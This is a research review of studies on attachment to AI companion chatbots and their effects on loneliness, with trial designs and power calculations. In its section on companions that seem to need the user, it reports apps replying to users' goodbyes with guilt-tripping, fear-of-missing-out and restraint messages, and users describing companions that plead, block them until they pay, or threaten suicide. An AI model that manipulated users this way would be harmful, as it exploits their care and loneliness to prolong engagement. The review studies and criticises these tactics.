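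Since everyone had the same few minutes a day, the difference must come from the chatbot's manner. People can therefore begin to show signs of attachment to a chatbot they can reach only briefly. The signs were modest, however, and mild sadness at the end of a study is much less severe than the grief of some Replika users.

The experiment also complicates the idea that relief drives people back. Warm models improved mood more than cold ones straight after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month, and their lead in how engaging people found them fell from 11 points to 4. Separation distress rose over the same period, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", and classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that one additional person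 will show this pattern for every 23 who get a warm model instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if they also discuss personal matters.

People who talked with the chatbot about personal matters scored higher on reliance than those who talked about policy, by 7 points in the first week and 10 points in the fourth. The reliance measure included wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, which is close to wanting more access. Memory made little difference to most outcomes, perhaps because warm models seemed to remember people even when the models didn't.

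To study the effect of repeated contact, Kirk and colleagues recruited a further 1,506 people who had only one conversation. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% of those who had used it for a month did so. Their odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of the single-conversation group, which implies that roughly 28% of that group did so. This supports the view that repeated contact builds the bond. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups, and the month-long users had also spent more time in the study, so they may have said goodbye out of politeness.

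### An experiment that could settle it

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to different hours of access to a companion and then measured attachment. The 21-day trial that compared a companion with word games, published as *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), varied the activity and not the access. A direct test would cross access with manner:

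| | Warm manner | Neutral manner |
|---|---|---|
| Any hour | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| One fixed hour a day | Group 3 | Group 4 |

All four groups would use the same language model with the same memory. The chatbot would never write first, so it would place no demands on users. The trial should last at least eight weeks, since the XiaoIce user took about seven to reach almost daily use. Besides asking about feelings, researchers could record whom participants turned to first after bad news. In the fixed-hour groups, the app could also count attempts to open it outside those hours, which would show how often people wanted it then.

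The number of participants a study needs depends on the size of the effect the researchers want to detect. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations, for example, is small and would move an average person to about the 58th percentile. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. To meet both standards, the effect must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance.

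To find the overall effect of access, the researchers would compare everyone with any-hour access to everyone with a fixed hour. With *n* people on each side, the standard error is √(2/*n*) standard deviations, so

0.2 = 2.8 × √(2/*n*)

*n* = 2 × (2.8/0.2)² = 2 × 196 = 392.

That makes 784 people in all, or 196 in each of the four groups.

An interaction would mean that access has a different effect with a warm chatbot than with a neutral one. The researchers would calculate the effect of access within each manner and subtract one from the other. Four group averages now contribute error, so with *n* people in each group the standard error is √(4/*n*), and

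*n* = 4 × (2.8/0.2)² = 4 × 196 = 784.

The trial needs 784 people in each of its four groups, or 3,136 in total. If 11% dropped out, as in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, the researchers would have to recruit about 3,500.

Researchers should plan for the larger number, because attachment theory implies that access matters when the companion is responsive and little when it is not. If any-hour access added 0.2 standard deviations of attachment with the warm chatbot and nothing with the neutral one, the overall effect of access would be only 0.1, which also takes 3,136 people to detect. A trial of 784 would probably miss both the overall effect and the difference between the chatbots, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that availability doesn't matter.

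Even a large trial would be hard to interpret, because people who can use a companion at any hour will probably talk to it more, and the extra conversation could explain any greater attachment. A fifth group could have access at any hour but only 60 minutes a day in total. If its members became more attached than the fixed-hour group with the same warm chatbot, then choosing when to talk would matter, not just the amount of conversation. A sixth group could get its 60 minutes at an unpredictable time each day, which would test whether intermittent access creates stronger attachment.

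The trial would also carry some risk, because it would try to make people attached to a chatbot and then take it away. Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants continuously. Hwang and colleagues recommend that study chatbots detect signs of harmful reliance, help people disengage and alert the researchers.

If the fixed-hour users became as attached as the others, limiting the hours of companion apps would do little to weaken the bond, and regulators would have more reason to look at how the companions talk.

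## Companions that seem to need the user

AI companions can act needy. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* draws on interviews with 16 young adults who had dated AI companions. A 20-year-old woman described telling her companion good morning and that she loved him. He then asked over and over whether she really did, and her assurances never satisfied him. "It felt like deep down he was really insecure," she said. A 24-year-old man told his companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying it.

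Both users ended up looking after the companion. Attachment theory explains why people seek comfort, but psychologists explain caregiving separately.

### Seeking comfort and giving it

Colledani, Mikulincer and colleagues (2025), in *Using the K‐Means Node Clustering Method and ROC Curve Analysis*, describe the caregiving system as an inborn motivation to care for others in need. A toddler's attachment system is at work when she is frightened by a dog and runs to her father, and his caregiving system is at work when he picks her up. Adult partners usually take turns in the two roles.

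Effective caregivers respond to others' needs and can stop when nobody needs or wants their help. Anxious caregivers find it hard to stop. They exaggerate other people's needs and help at the wrong moments, often because they want to feel indispensable. In the questionnaire that Colledani and colleagues used, one sign of this is agreeing with "I often get anxious when I think nobody needs my help". Such people might become especially attached to a companion that keeps saying it needs them, though the questionnaire concerns care for other humans.

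De Freitas argues that AI companions can engage both systems. Suppose a woman talks to her companion every night because it calms her. If she closes the app, she gives up that comfort, and if the companion has just written that it dreads being alone, she also seems to be abandoning someone in distress. De Freitas uses the term "caregiving-system capture" for cases where the app simulates distress and the user's wish to help makes it harder to leave.

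He also uses the idea to explain how a companion might crowd out other people. The usual explanations are that it satisfies the user's need for company, or that it spares the user the unpredictability of humans. De Freitas adds that users may give the companion the care they would otherwise give to friends and family. He suspects that the most vulnerable are adolescents and older people who have lost the relatives or pets they used to look after, but he cites no study that tested this.

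### How companion apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas's main evidence is an audit he published with two colleagues, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They studied the moment when users leave because a goodbye clearly shows that the user wants to stop. In a preliminary study of three apps, nearly a quarter of users said goodbye before leaving, and users were more likely to do so after longer conversations.

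The audit covered six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish, which focuses on mental health and wellbeing. A language model played the user for four exchanges and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two people independently judged whether each reply was manipulative.

The rates of manipulative replies were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI, 13.5% for Chai and zero for Flourish. The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. With Flourish included, 374 of the 1,200 replies (31%) were manipulative. Accounts that mention only five apps, including De Freitas's own later paper, leave Flourish out.

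| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer to a question | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 16% |
| Restraint | Pretends to hold the user back | 13% |
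| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to 107%, presumably because some replies used two tactics. Only emotional neglect clearly presents the chatbot as suffering, and it appeared in about 79 of the replies to 1,000 farewells across the five apps, or 8%. So appeals to caregiving were much less common than the headline figure suggests, at least after four exchanges with a new user. The audit can't show what the apps write to someone who has used them for a year.

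### Whether the replies kept people talking

The researchers next tested five of the tactics on 1,161 adults. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot named Jessie and then had to send a farewell. Jessie replied with a randomly chosen message, either a neutral goodbye or a manipulative message taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary companion app that ended with either one of the same messages or a neutral one. They then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

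| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (separate experiment, 100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint: "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
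| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people talking longer than the neutral goodbye. The often-repeated claim that they raise engagement up to 14 times refers to the number of messages, and the starting point was about one extra message for every four people. (The averages in the table give a ratio nearer 16.)

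The plea of need had the smallest effect, adding 26 seconds on average. The standard deviation was 91 seconds, so a few people who stayed for minutes must account for much of that average.

Participants also rated how they felt when Jessie's reply arrived. Curiosity explained why the hint of something more worked so well. Anger led people to send more messages under every tactic, often to object, but did not make them stay longer. Neither enjoyment nor guilt, the feeling closest to De Freitas's theory, explained any of the effects. The researchers had expected the result for guilt, because guilt usually arises between people who are already close.

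The participants' messages fit the theory better than their ratings do. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote back after a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. Among those whose chatbot had pleaded that it needed them, 54% were polite. One person told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too." Another wrote that the chatbot was going to stop existing, and added "lol". Reassuring a chatbot may be a sign of caregiving, but people also say kind things to strangers out of good manners.

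People don't always notice that a reply is manipulative. In the podcast *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says they are bad at detecting the fear-of-missing-out tactic. His own data partly contradict him, since readers rated that message as more manipulative than the neutral one, though it didn't make them want to leave the app. Noticing may still help, because people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity, according to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), a webinar summary of the updated research.

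### The Tamagotchi's needs and the companion's

Karpas compares AI companions with the Tamagotchi, but their needs work differently.

A Tamagotchi could die of neglect, but a chatbot companion usually expresses need only in its messages, and nothing happens to it while the user is away. One woman in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* logged back into Replika several years after she had stopped using it, and her companion wrote that it had missed her.

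But a user can't satisfy a need that exists only in a chatbot's words. A child who had fed and cleaned a Tamagotchi could put it in a pocket for a few hours without guilt, because the toy signaled when to, in the terms Colledani and colleagues use, suspend caregiving. The woman who had to swear her love every morning never got such a signal from her companion.

A Tamagotchi beeped regardless of what its owner was doing. A companion's appeal to stay comes in response to the user's goodbye, when it has the best chance of changing their mind. Some companions also message users first. When another participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* visited her boyfriend's city, her companion sent notifications asking why she was with him instead.

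Bandai made its money when it sold a virtual pet, and it earned nothing more if the owner spent longer caring for it. Companies that sell AI companions can charge for continued contact. A 23-year-old woman said that her AI boyfriend blocked her after arguments, and that she used up her free daily messages trying to win him back and then had to pay. Her account can't show that the company planned this, but it shows how a quarrel can bring in revenue.

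The Tamagotchi's death was a clear ending, which companion apps lack. *"Death" of a Chatbot*, an analysis of user communities, suggests that people reach closure more easily when they end the relationship themselves and the ending is clearly final. A chatbot's plea to stay interferes with that kind of ending. The woman who later returned to Replika had decided to delete it after an exam, and said that the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything".

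### Fiction, irritation and extra minutes

Some of the replies that the audit counted as manipulation may be fiction that users enjoy. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and fans of a jealous vampire character may want him to bar the door. This explanation is weaker for Replika, where the researchers created a new profile for each conversation and 31% of the replies still counted as manipulative.

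People who chat with a fictional character have not necessarily agreed to the drama that follows. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* describes a 21-year-old woman who dated a user-made character based on a figure from a book she didn't know. He seemed a gentleman at first, but when she wanted to break up, he threatened to kill himself. The threat may have suited the character, but it left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

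The audit also can't establish whether companies intended such replies. The researchers leave open whether they come from the developers' instructions, from training or from the model's general tendencies. The result for Flourish suggests that a company can avoid them, whatever the cause.

Another objection is that neediness puts people off. In the experiment with the imaginary app, people most wanted to leave it and warn others when it pleaded that it needed them or pretended to restrain them. One participant in the chat experiment complained on Reddit that Jessie had turned "possessive and clingy". A company that wants customers to renew for years would seem to have little reason to make its companions beg.

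However, these participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes at most, or had only read a message. De Freitas found in earlier research that about half of Replika users have a romantic relationship with their companion, according to Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). A plea that seems absurd from a stranger might move someone who has messaged the same character for a year, as it would between people.

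Users may feel guilt and obligation towards a companion even when they know it is artificial. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* found this in an analysis of 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had judged relevant to teenagers. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so the posts can't show how common these feelings are.

The experiments are also weak evidence about bonds, because people can stay longer without becoming more attached. Most of those who wrote again were still trying to leave, and some were annoyed. The researchers didn't measure attachment after the farewell or record whether anyone wanted to talk to Jessie again. Real chat logs have a similar limitation. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message of romantic interest from either side, and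 also ran longer after the chatbot had misrepresented its sentience. But such messages may be more common when people are already absorbed in a conversation.

### Two predictions that nobody seems to have tested

De Freitas's theory makes two predictions that could distinguish it from simpler explanations. The first is that appeals for care should work better on more attached users. If comfort and concern were separate reasons to stay whose effects simply added up, an appeal for care would delay everyone's departure by about the same amount. De Freitas expects it to delay attached users more, because they have more to lose when the companion seems to be suffering.

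The researchers came closest to testing this when they assigned 1,160 people to talk for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The manipulative reply was equally effective in both groups. But they used the fear-of-missing-out message, which relies on curiosity, and ten more minutes are unlikely to create an attachment. They acknowledge that pleas based on guilt might become stronger in longer or more intimate relationships.

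A proper test could build on the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which a warm chatbot produced more signs of attachment than a cold one. On the last day, the chatbot would give a random half of each group a neutral goodbye and plead with the other half to stay. De Freitas would be right if the plea prolonged the chat more in the warm group than in the cold group, say by four minutes rather than one.

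His other prediction concerns why heavy users might see less of other people. Feelings such as guilt and responsibility towards the companion should explain part of the link, even after researchers account for how much comfort the user gets from it. In a simple form, they would estimate two equations:

guilt = *a* × use + other influences

time with people = −*b* × guilt − *c* × comfort − *d* × use + other influences

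The reduction in time with other people explained by guilt is *a* × *b*. If each extra hour of daily use went with 2 more points of guilt (*a*), and each point went with 6 fewer minutes a day with other people (*b*), guilt would account for 12 fewer minutes a day. The theory requires this reduction to stay above zero after controlling for comfort. Even then, lonely people might feel guiltier, so researchers would also need to vary the companion's pleas at random and follow users for months.

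No published study appears to have tested either prediction by late 2026, though researchers have some of the tools to do so. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) includes a questionnaire with the statement "I feel guilty when I have not interacted with the AI for a while," but groups it under emotional dependence with statements about sadness at losing the AI. A total score would therefore mix the wish to be comforted with the wish to look after the companion, and researchers must measure the two separately to test De Freitas's theory.

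## Effects on loneliness and wellbeing

Companies often market companions as a remedy for loneliness. For *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) interviewed Replika's chief executive and investors, who all suggested that people use the app because they are lonely and that it helps. The researchers then tested this claim in a series of experiments, which are still the best evidence for it. Trials and surveys lasting longer than a week have been much less encouraging.

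### Fifteen minutes with a companion

De Freitas and colleagues recruited 601 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned each a 15-minute activity. Some talked to an AI companion, some to a chatbot they believed was a person, and some to another participant. Others watched YouTube or did nothing. Everyone rated their loneliness before and after on a three-question version of the UCLA scale, scored here from 0 to 100.

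| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot believed to be a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The companion reduced loneliness by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. It did 11.7 points better than doing nothing, which made people lonelier, but only 3.7 points better than YouTube and 0.3 points worse than a human stranger.

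De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the companion relieved loneliness about as well as a person did and better than YouTube, but the groups were too small to be sure of either. Judging by the published test statistics, the difference between companion and person has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the true difference could be six or seven points in either direction, which is as large as the relief. The companion's 3.7-point advantage over YouTube has a standard error of about 2.4, so it could also be due to chance.

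The researchers also dropped 305 of the 601 participants for failing a confusingly worded check question, though the results held when those participants were included. In the deception group, they analysed only the 37% who believed that the chatbot was human. People having an unusually good conversation may have been easier to fool, so the large drop in that row doesn't show that the belief itself helped.

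People who answer the same loneliness questions twice in 15 minutes may guess what the researchers hope to find. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran another experiment that measured loneliness only after the conversation, and people who had talked to the companion still reported less loneliness than the comparison participants. They also found that people underestimated how much the conversation would help, which may discourage some lonely people from trying a companion.

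The researchers attribute the relief mainly to "feeling heard", the sense of being understood and listened to with attention, empathy and respect. They tested this by comparing a caring companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a more basic chatbot. Feeling heard explained more of the drop in loneliness than the chatbot's conversational skill did. However, people rated how heard and how lonely they felt after the same conversation, so simply enjoying the chat could have improved both ratings.

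### A week of daily conversations

In a longer experiment, 314 people completed a 15-minute conversation each day for seven days with a companion that ran on GPT-4 and kept notes about them. A control group of 362 people only answered the loneliness questions each day. The companion group's average loneliness score was 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 after it. Their scores after chatting were about 5.5 points lower than the control group's, though the daily difference was statistically significant on only four of the seven days.

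The relief did not build up from day to day. Over the week, the companion group's loneliness before the conversation fell by about 1.4 points a day, but the control group's loneliness fell just as fast without a companion. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that both groups may have found the daily check-ins caring. In his later review, De Freitas describes the benefit as acute rather than durable.

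The control group is a weak point here, because it spent about a minute and a half a day on the study while the companion group spent 20 minutes. Almost any pleasant activity might have done better than a short questionnaire. More people also dropped out of the companion group (23% against 14%), and those who found the conversations dull had the most reason to leave.

Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's summary of the research, reports that a companion reduced loneliness more than keeping a journal did, and that lonelier people benefited more. The second result is partly because people who are only slightly lonely to begin with have little room to improve.

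### Three weeks against word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, a 21-day trial by the Princeton psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, has a better comparison group. Participants were asked to spend at least 10 minutes a day either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Both activities are solitary, involve typing and reward people for coming back. Participants had to upload time-stamped screenshots as proof, and they did their assigned activity 6.6 days a week on average.

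The 155 people who finished showed no significant difference in loneliness, measured on the full 20-question UCLA scale, or in social health, a measure of belonging and satisfaction with relationships.

A trial of this size could easily miss a small effect. With about 78 people in each group, it could reliably detect a difference of

2.8 × √(2/78) ≈ 0.45 standard deviations.

Adjusting for people's starting scores could improve on this. Even so, the reduction in loneliness that De Freitas and colleagues measured was only 0.20 to 0.25 standard deviations. Three weeks with Replika probably didn't greatly change anyone's social life, but a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

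The groups did differ in how much they wanted conversation, support or company at the moment they were asked. On a scale from 1 to 5, the chatbot group averaged 1.95 after a week and the word-game group 1.46. The gap was similar after two weeks and had disappeared by the end of the study. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a greater desire to connect with other people. That could be good if the chatbot gave people a taste for company, or bad if it left them wanting company they weren't getting.

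The participants who found the chatbot more humanlike and reported greater benefits for their relationships did not have better social-health scores, so they may have been describing how much they liked the chatbot.

Four weeks after the trial, 40 of the 65 word-game players who replied (62%) had continued playing for at least some of that time, and 26 were still playing. Of the 65 chatbot users who replied, 14 (22%) had continued, and 6 were still chatting. This offers some reassurance that not everyone who tries a companion becomes hooked. But the researchers assigned the chatbot to people who had not sought one out, and the few who continued are of most interest.

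The six-week college study that De Freitas cites also found less loneliness and better wellbeing among students who used its wellness-oriented companion than among those without the app. This kind of companion is closer to a therapy chatbot than to Replika. The result doesn't conflict with Guingrich and Graziano's, because their study compared a companion with Wordle rather than with no app.

### Two weeks against a stranger

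UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a University of British Columbia trial in which Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know, some wrote a one-sentence journal entry, and some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot that listened, validated their feelings and checked in on them.

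404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9%. Texting Sam, the chatbot, was no better than keeping a journal, which took a few seconds a day.

De Freitas and colleagues found that a companion reduced loneliness as much as a stranger did and more than journaling, but they measured loneliness within minutes of the activity. Li and colleagues measured it on day 15, which may explain why their results differ. Students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, but this improvement didn't lead to less loneliness two weeks later.

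The result also suggests that feeling heard is not enough, since Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did but helped less. Li suggests that people also need to give support, and the students did respond in kind more often to a person than to Sam. If Li is right, a companion that seemed to need comfort might relieve loneliness better than a purely supportive one, though such companions can also make users feel guilty.

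There are simpler explanations for the human pairs' advantage. They had met beforehand, and De Freitas notes that a human peer may lead to other people. A student who texts a classmate every day may sit next to her in a lecture and meet her flatmates. Students with human partners were also the most likely to continue after the trial. If the advantage comes from meeting people, a better chatbot won't remove it.

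### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied more people but had no group without a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 981 adults who were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each of the nine groups used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and discussed personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Participants exchanged over 300,000 messages with the chatbot.

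The first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, from March 2025, reported some differences between the groups. For example, voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence more than text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. A revised version, also from 2025, detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Headlines about the first version are therefore a poor guide to whether voice chatbots are better or worse for people.

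Across all groups, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialising slightly less. Without a comparison group that didn't use ChatGPT, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT caused either change. Perhaps people felt less lonely because taking part in a study gave their days some structure.

The best-known finding is that people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, saw less of other people and showed more dependence and problematic use. Guingrich and Graziano point out that the coefficients were very small, at most 0.06, and may reflect only slight changes in people's lives. No one was assigned to heavy use, so people who were already lonely may have talked to ChatGPT for longer.

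Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, in which 89 people used a chatbot socially and emotionally every day and 60 used AI and the internet as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and they came to like spending time with other people more. This is evidence against the idea that companions turn people away from human company, though it is based on what participants said they liked, not on how much time they spent with others.

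Trials of this size also can't detect rare but severe harms. If a chatbot contributed to a suicide attempt by one user in 10,000, a trial of 981 people would have about a 90% chance of including no such case.

### A year of use

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults four times over 12 months without directing their chatbot use. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, the study had 2,149 participants from the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia, and 979 completed all four surveys. Each survey asked how often participants had used chatbots socially over the past four months, for example for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

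Folk and Dunn's results depend on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots tended to become lonelier afterwards. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected tended to increase their chatbot use afterwards, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict later connection.

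Together the two results suggest a vicious circle, in which isolation leads people to chatbots and chatbots make them feel more isolated, but the evidence for each half comes from a different measure. Chatbots may make people feel more alone within a few months without changing how many friends they have or how well they fit in. The result from the single question may also be a fluke, since one question gives a noisier measurement than a full scale. Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes the study as exploratory, and another group of researchers would need to repeat it.

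### Whether companions displace human contact

The most common explanation for how companions could make users lonelier is *displacement*, meaning that time with a companion replaces time with people. *Living with AI Companions*, published in September 2026, provides the most direct test so far. In the second of the study's two surveys, Character.AI users also reported how much time they spent with others in person.

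Users who engaged more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Both links were weak. People one standard deviation above average in intensity of use were 0.17 standard deviations below average in time with others. Each standard deviation of time with others went with about 0.14 standard deviations of wellbeing. The effect that runs through human contact is therefore

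−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 standard deviations,

enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th.

The order of events is also uncertain. The researchers measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing in the same survey, with no earlier figure for time with people. A user who became depressed between the surveys, and only then saw her friends less and used Character.AI more, would fit the displacement theory. The researchers did account for wellbeing at the first survey, but this doesn't account for changes between the surveys. Chatbot use at the first survey had no significant direct association with wellbeing a year later.

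Most people who didn't answer the second survey had left the website where the researchers recruited them. People with lower wellbeing at the start were more likely to answer it, and the most intensive users were less likely to. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but they could only account for differences they had measured.

Some evidence that chatbots replace human conversation comes from users themselves. De Freitas notes that in Common Sense Media's 2025 survey of teenagers, about a third had taken a serious matter to an AI companion when they could have discussed it with a human being. The survey couldn't distinguish teenagers who would otherwise have talked to someone, such as a parent, from those who would have told nobody, in which case the chatbot displaced no conversation.

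Most people don't spend enough time with a companion for it to crowd out much else. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, 78% of regular users said their sessions lasted 30 minutes or less, which could easily come out of time spent watching television. To find out what companion use replaces, researchers would have to have participants keep daily diaries before and after they start using one, but so far they have mostly asked general questions about social life.

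Yutong Zhang, a researcher on *Living with AI Companions*, calls AI companionship a "social snack", according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*. It relieves some of the loneliness that might otherwise have led someone to seek out other people. People with few friends may be the most drawn to it and have the least human contact to lose.

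If chatbots do displace human contact, this also affects users' friends and relatives. When a woman stops ringing her brother in the evenings, he has fewer conversations too, even if he has never used a chatbot. No trial described here measured loneliness among users' friends and relatives.

### Similar use, different outcomes

Users differ widely in ways that averages don't show. Liu and colleagues found that people with longer sessions were slightly lonelier, but session length accounted for only about 1% of the variation in loneliness. The link was no longer significant once they controlled for personality and social networks. Having few social contacts, a tendency to worry and problematic use of the chatbot all predicted loneliness better than session length did.

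Liu and colleagues also sorted users into seven profiles. The two with the highest levels of problematic use differed sharply in loneliness and social contact. "Fulfilled dependent users", 18% of the sample, had long sessions, below-average loneliness and adequate social contact. "Lonely moderate users", 14%, were very lonely and had little contact with others. The profiles overlapped so much that many people could have belonged to more than one, so they are better read as rough descriptions than as distinct types of person. They do show that people can rely heavily on a companion and still have a contented social life.

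*Self-Expansion Through AI*, from November 2026, sorts the 467 companion users whom Banks had surveyed for her questionnaire into five profiles. The 8% who treated the AI almost entirely as a tool were the loneliest group, scoring 4.1 out of 7. The 6.5%, or about 30 people, who felt extremely close to it were the least lonely, at 2.6.

This is only weak evidence in the companion companies' favor. The profiles explained only 4% of the variation in loneliness. People who are already doing well may find it easier to enjoy a companion, and people who were made miserable by one may have quit before the survey.

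The profiles explained 34% of the variation in whether people felt that the AI gave them closeness and care, much more than they explained for loneliness. But the researchers had sorted people partly by how close they felt to the AI, so those in the closest group were almost bound to say that it made them feel connected. Even so, a user can feel cared for by a companion and be about as lonely as everybody else.

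### How the findings can all be right

Many of these results look contradictory but answer different questions, most clearly when the studies cover different lengths of time. In an invented example, suppose a woman's loneliness score falls from 40 to 34 when she talks to her AI companion in the evening, but the habit gradually replaces her phone calls to friends and raises her usual score by 0.1 points a week. After a year, she scores about 45 before a conversation and 39 after it. A researcher who tested her before and after a conversation on any evening would correctly find that the companion reduced her loneliness by 6 points, and one who compared her scores a year apart would correctly find that she had become about 5 points lonelier.

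The comparison group matters for similar reasons. The same companion can do better than no activity, about as well as word games, and worse than a fellow student. For someone stuck at home at two in the morning, the alternative to a companion is doing nothing. A student in a hall of residence can talk to other students instead, and the trial at the University of British Columbia suggests that this would help her more.

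People who choose to use companions also differ from people assigned to use them in studies. De Freitas and colleagues examined 3,201 conversations on Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and found that users expressed loneliness in roughly 5% of them. Those conversations lasted an average of 34 minutes, compared with 18 for the rest. If lonely people talk for longer, heavy users will be lonelier on average even if the chatbot does them no harm.

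Most of the trials also asked for only 5 to 15 minutes of use a day, much less than the heaviest users choose. A harm that appears only at three hours a day wouldn't show up in such a trial, and researchers could hardly assign people that much use if they suspected it was harmful, so surveys are the main source of evidence on heavy use.

| Design | Example | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
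|---|---|---|---|
| One session, with randomly assigned activities | De Freitas and colleagues, 15 minutes | Whether a conversation eases loneliness at once | Whether the relief lasts |
| Daily sessions, compared with a questionnaire only | De Freitas and colleagues, 7 days | Whether the relief recurs and builds up | Whether another activity would work as well |
| Several weeks, compared with another activity | Guingrich and Graziano; UBC Psychology | Whether light, assigned use beats the alternative | Small effects, or the effects of heavy use that people choose |
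| Several weeks, comparing versions of a chatbot | Fang and colleagues | Whether voice or topic makes a difference | Whether using the chatbot is better than not using it |
| Panel survey over a year | Folk and Dunn; *Living with AI Companions* | How use and loneliness change together among people who choose for themselves | Whether something else caused both |
| Single survey | Liu and colleagues; *Self-Expansion Through AI* | Which kinds of users are lonely | Whether the companion had anything to do with it |

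The most useful missing study would combine the strengths of the trials and the panels. Researchers could recruit people about to start using a companion, ask a random half to wait six months, and compare the two groups' loneliness and contact with others. Some people in the waiting group would download an app anyway, which would make any effect harder to see. But the participants would be people who want a companion, and they could use it as much as they liked.

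Such a study should include people with few alternatives to a chatbot. Dunn, the senior author of the student trial, points out that university students have many chances to meet others, and that AI companions might be more valuable to isolated people such as older adults. A widower who seldom leaves his flat might not be able to find a stranger to text within a day, as the students in her trial could.

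## Documented harms and the limits placed on companions

Trials that last a few weeks can't detect rare, severe harms. Evidence of those harms comes mostly from users' online posts and families' allegations in court. Neither source can show how common a harm is, but both have led legislators and companies to limit what companions may do.

### Signs of addiction in users' posts

Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions. They had a language model pick out 8,207 interactions, in which a person expressed some need and the companion responded. The model gave the companion in each interaction a role, such as friend, coach or soulmate. It then looked for six signs of addiction, which the researchers took from the psychologist Mark Griffiths:

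- **Salience:** the activity dominates the person's thinking and behaviour.
- **Mood modification:** the person uses it to manage feelings.
- **Tolerance:** use escalates over time.
- **Withdrawal:** stopping brings distress.
- **Conflict:** it damages relationships, work or other goals.
- **Relapse:** attempts to quit fail.

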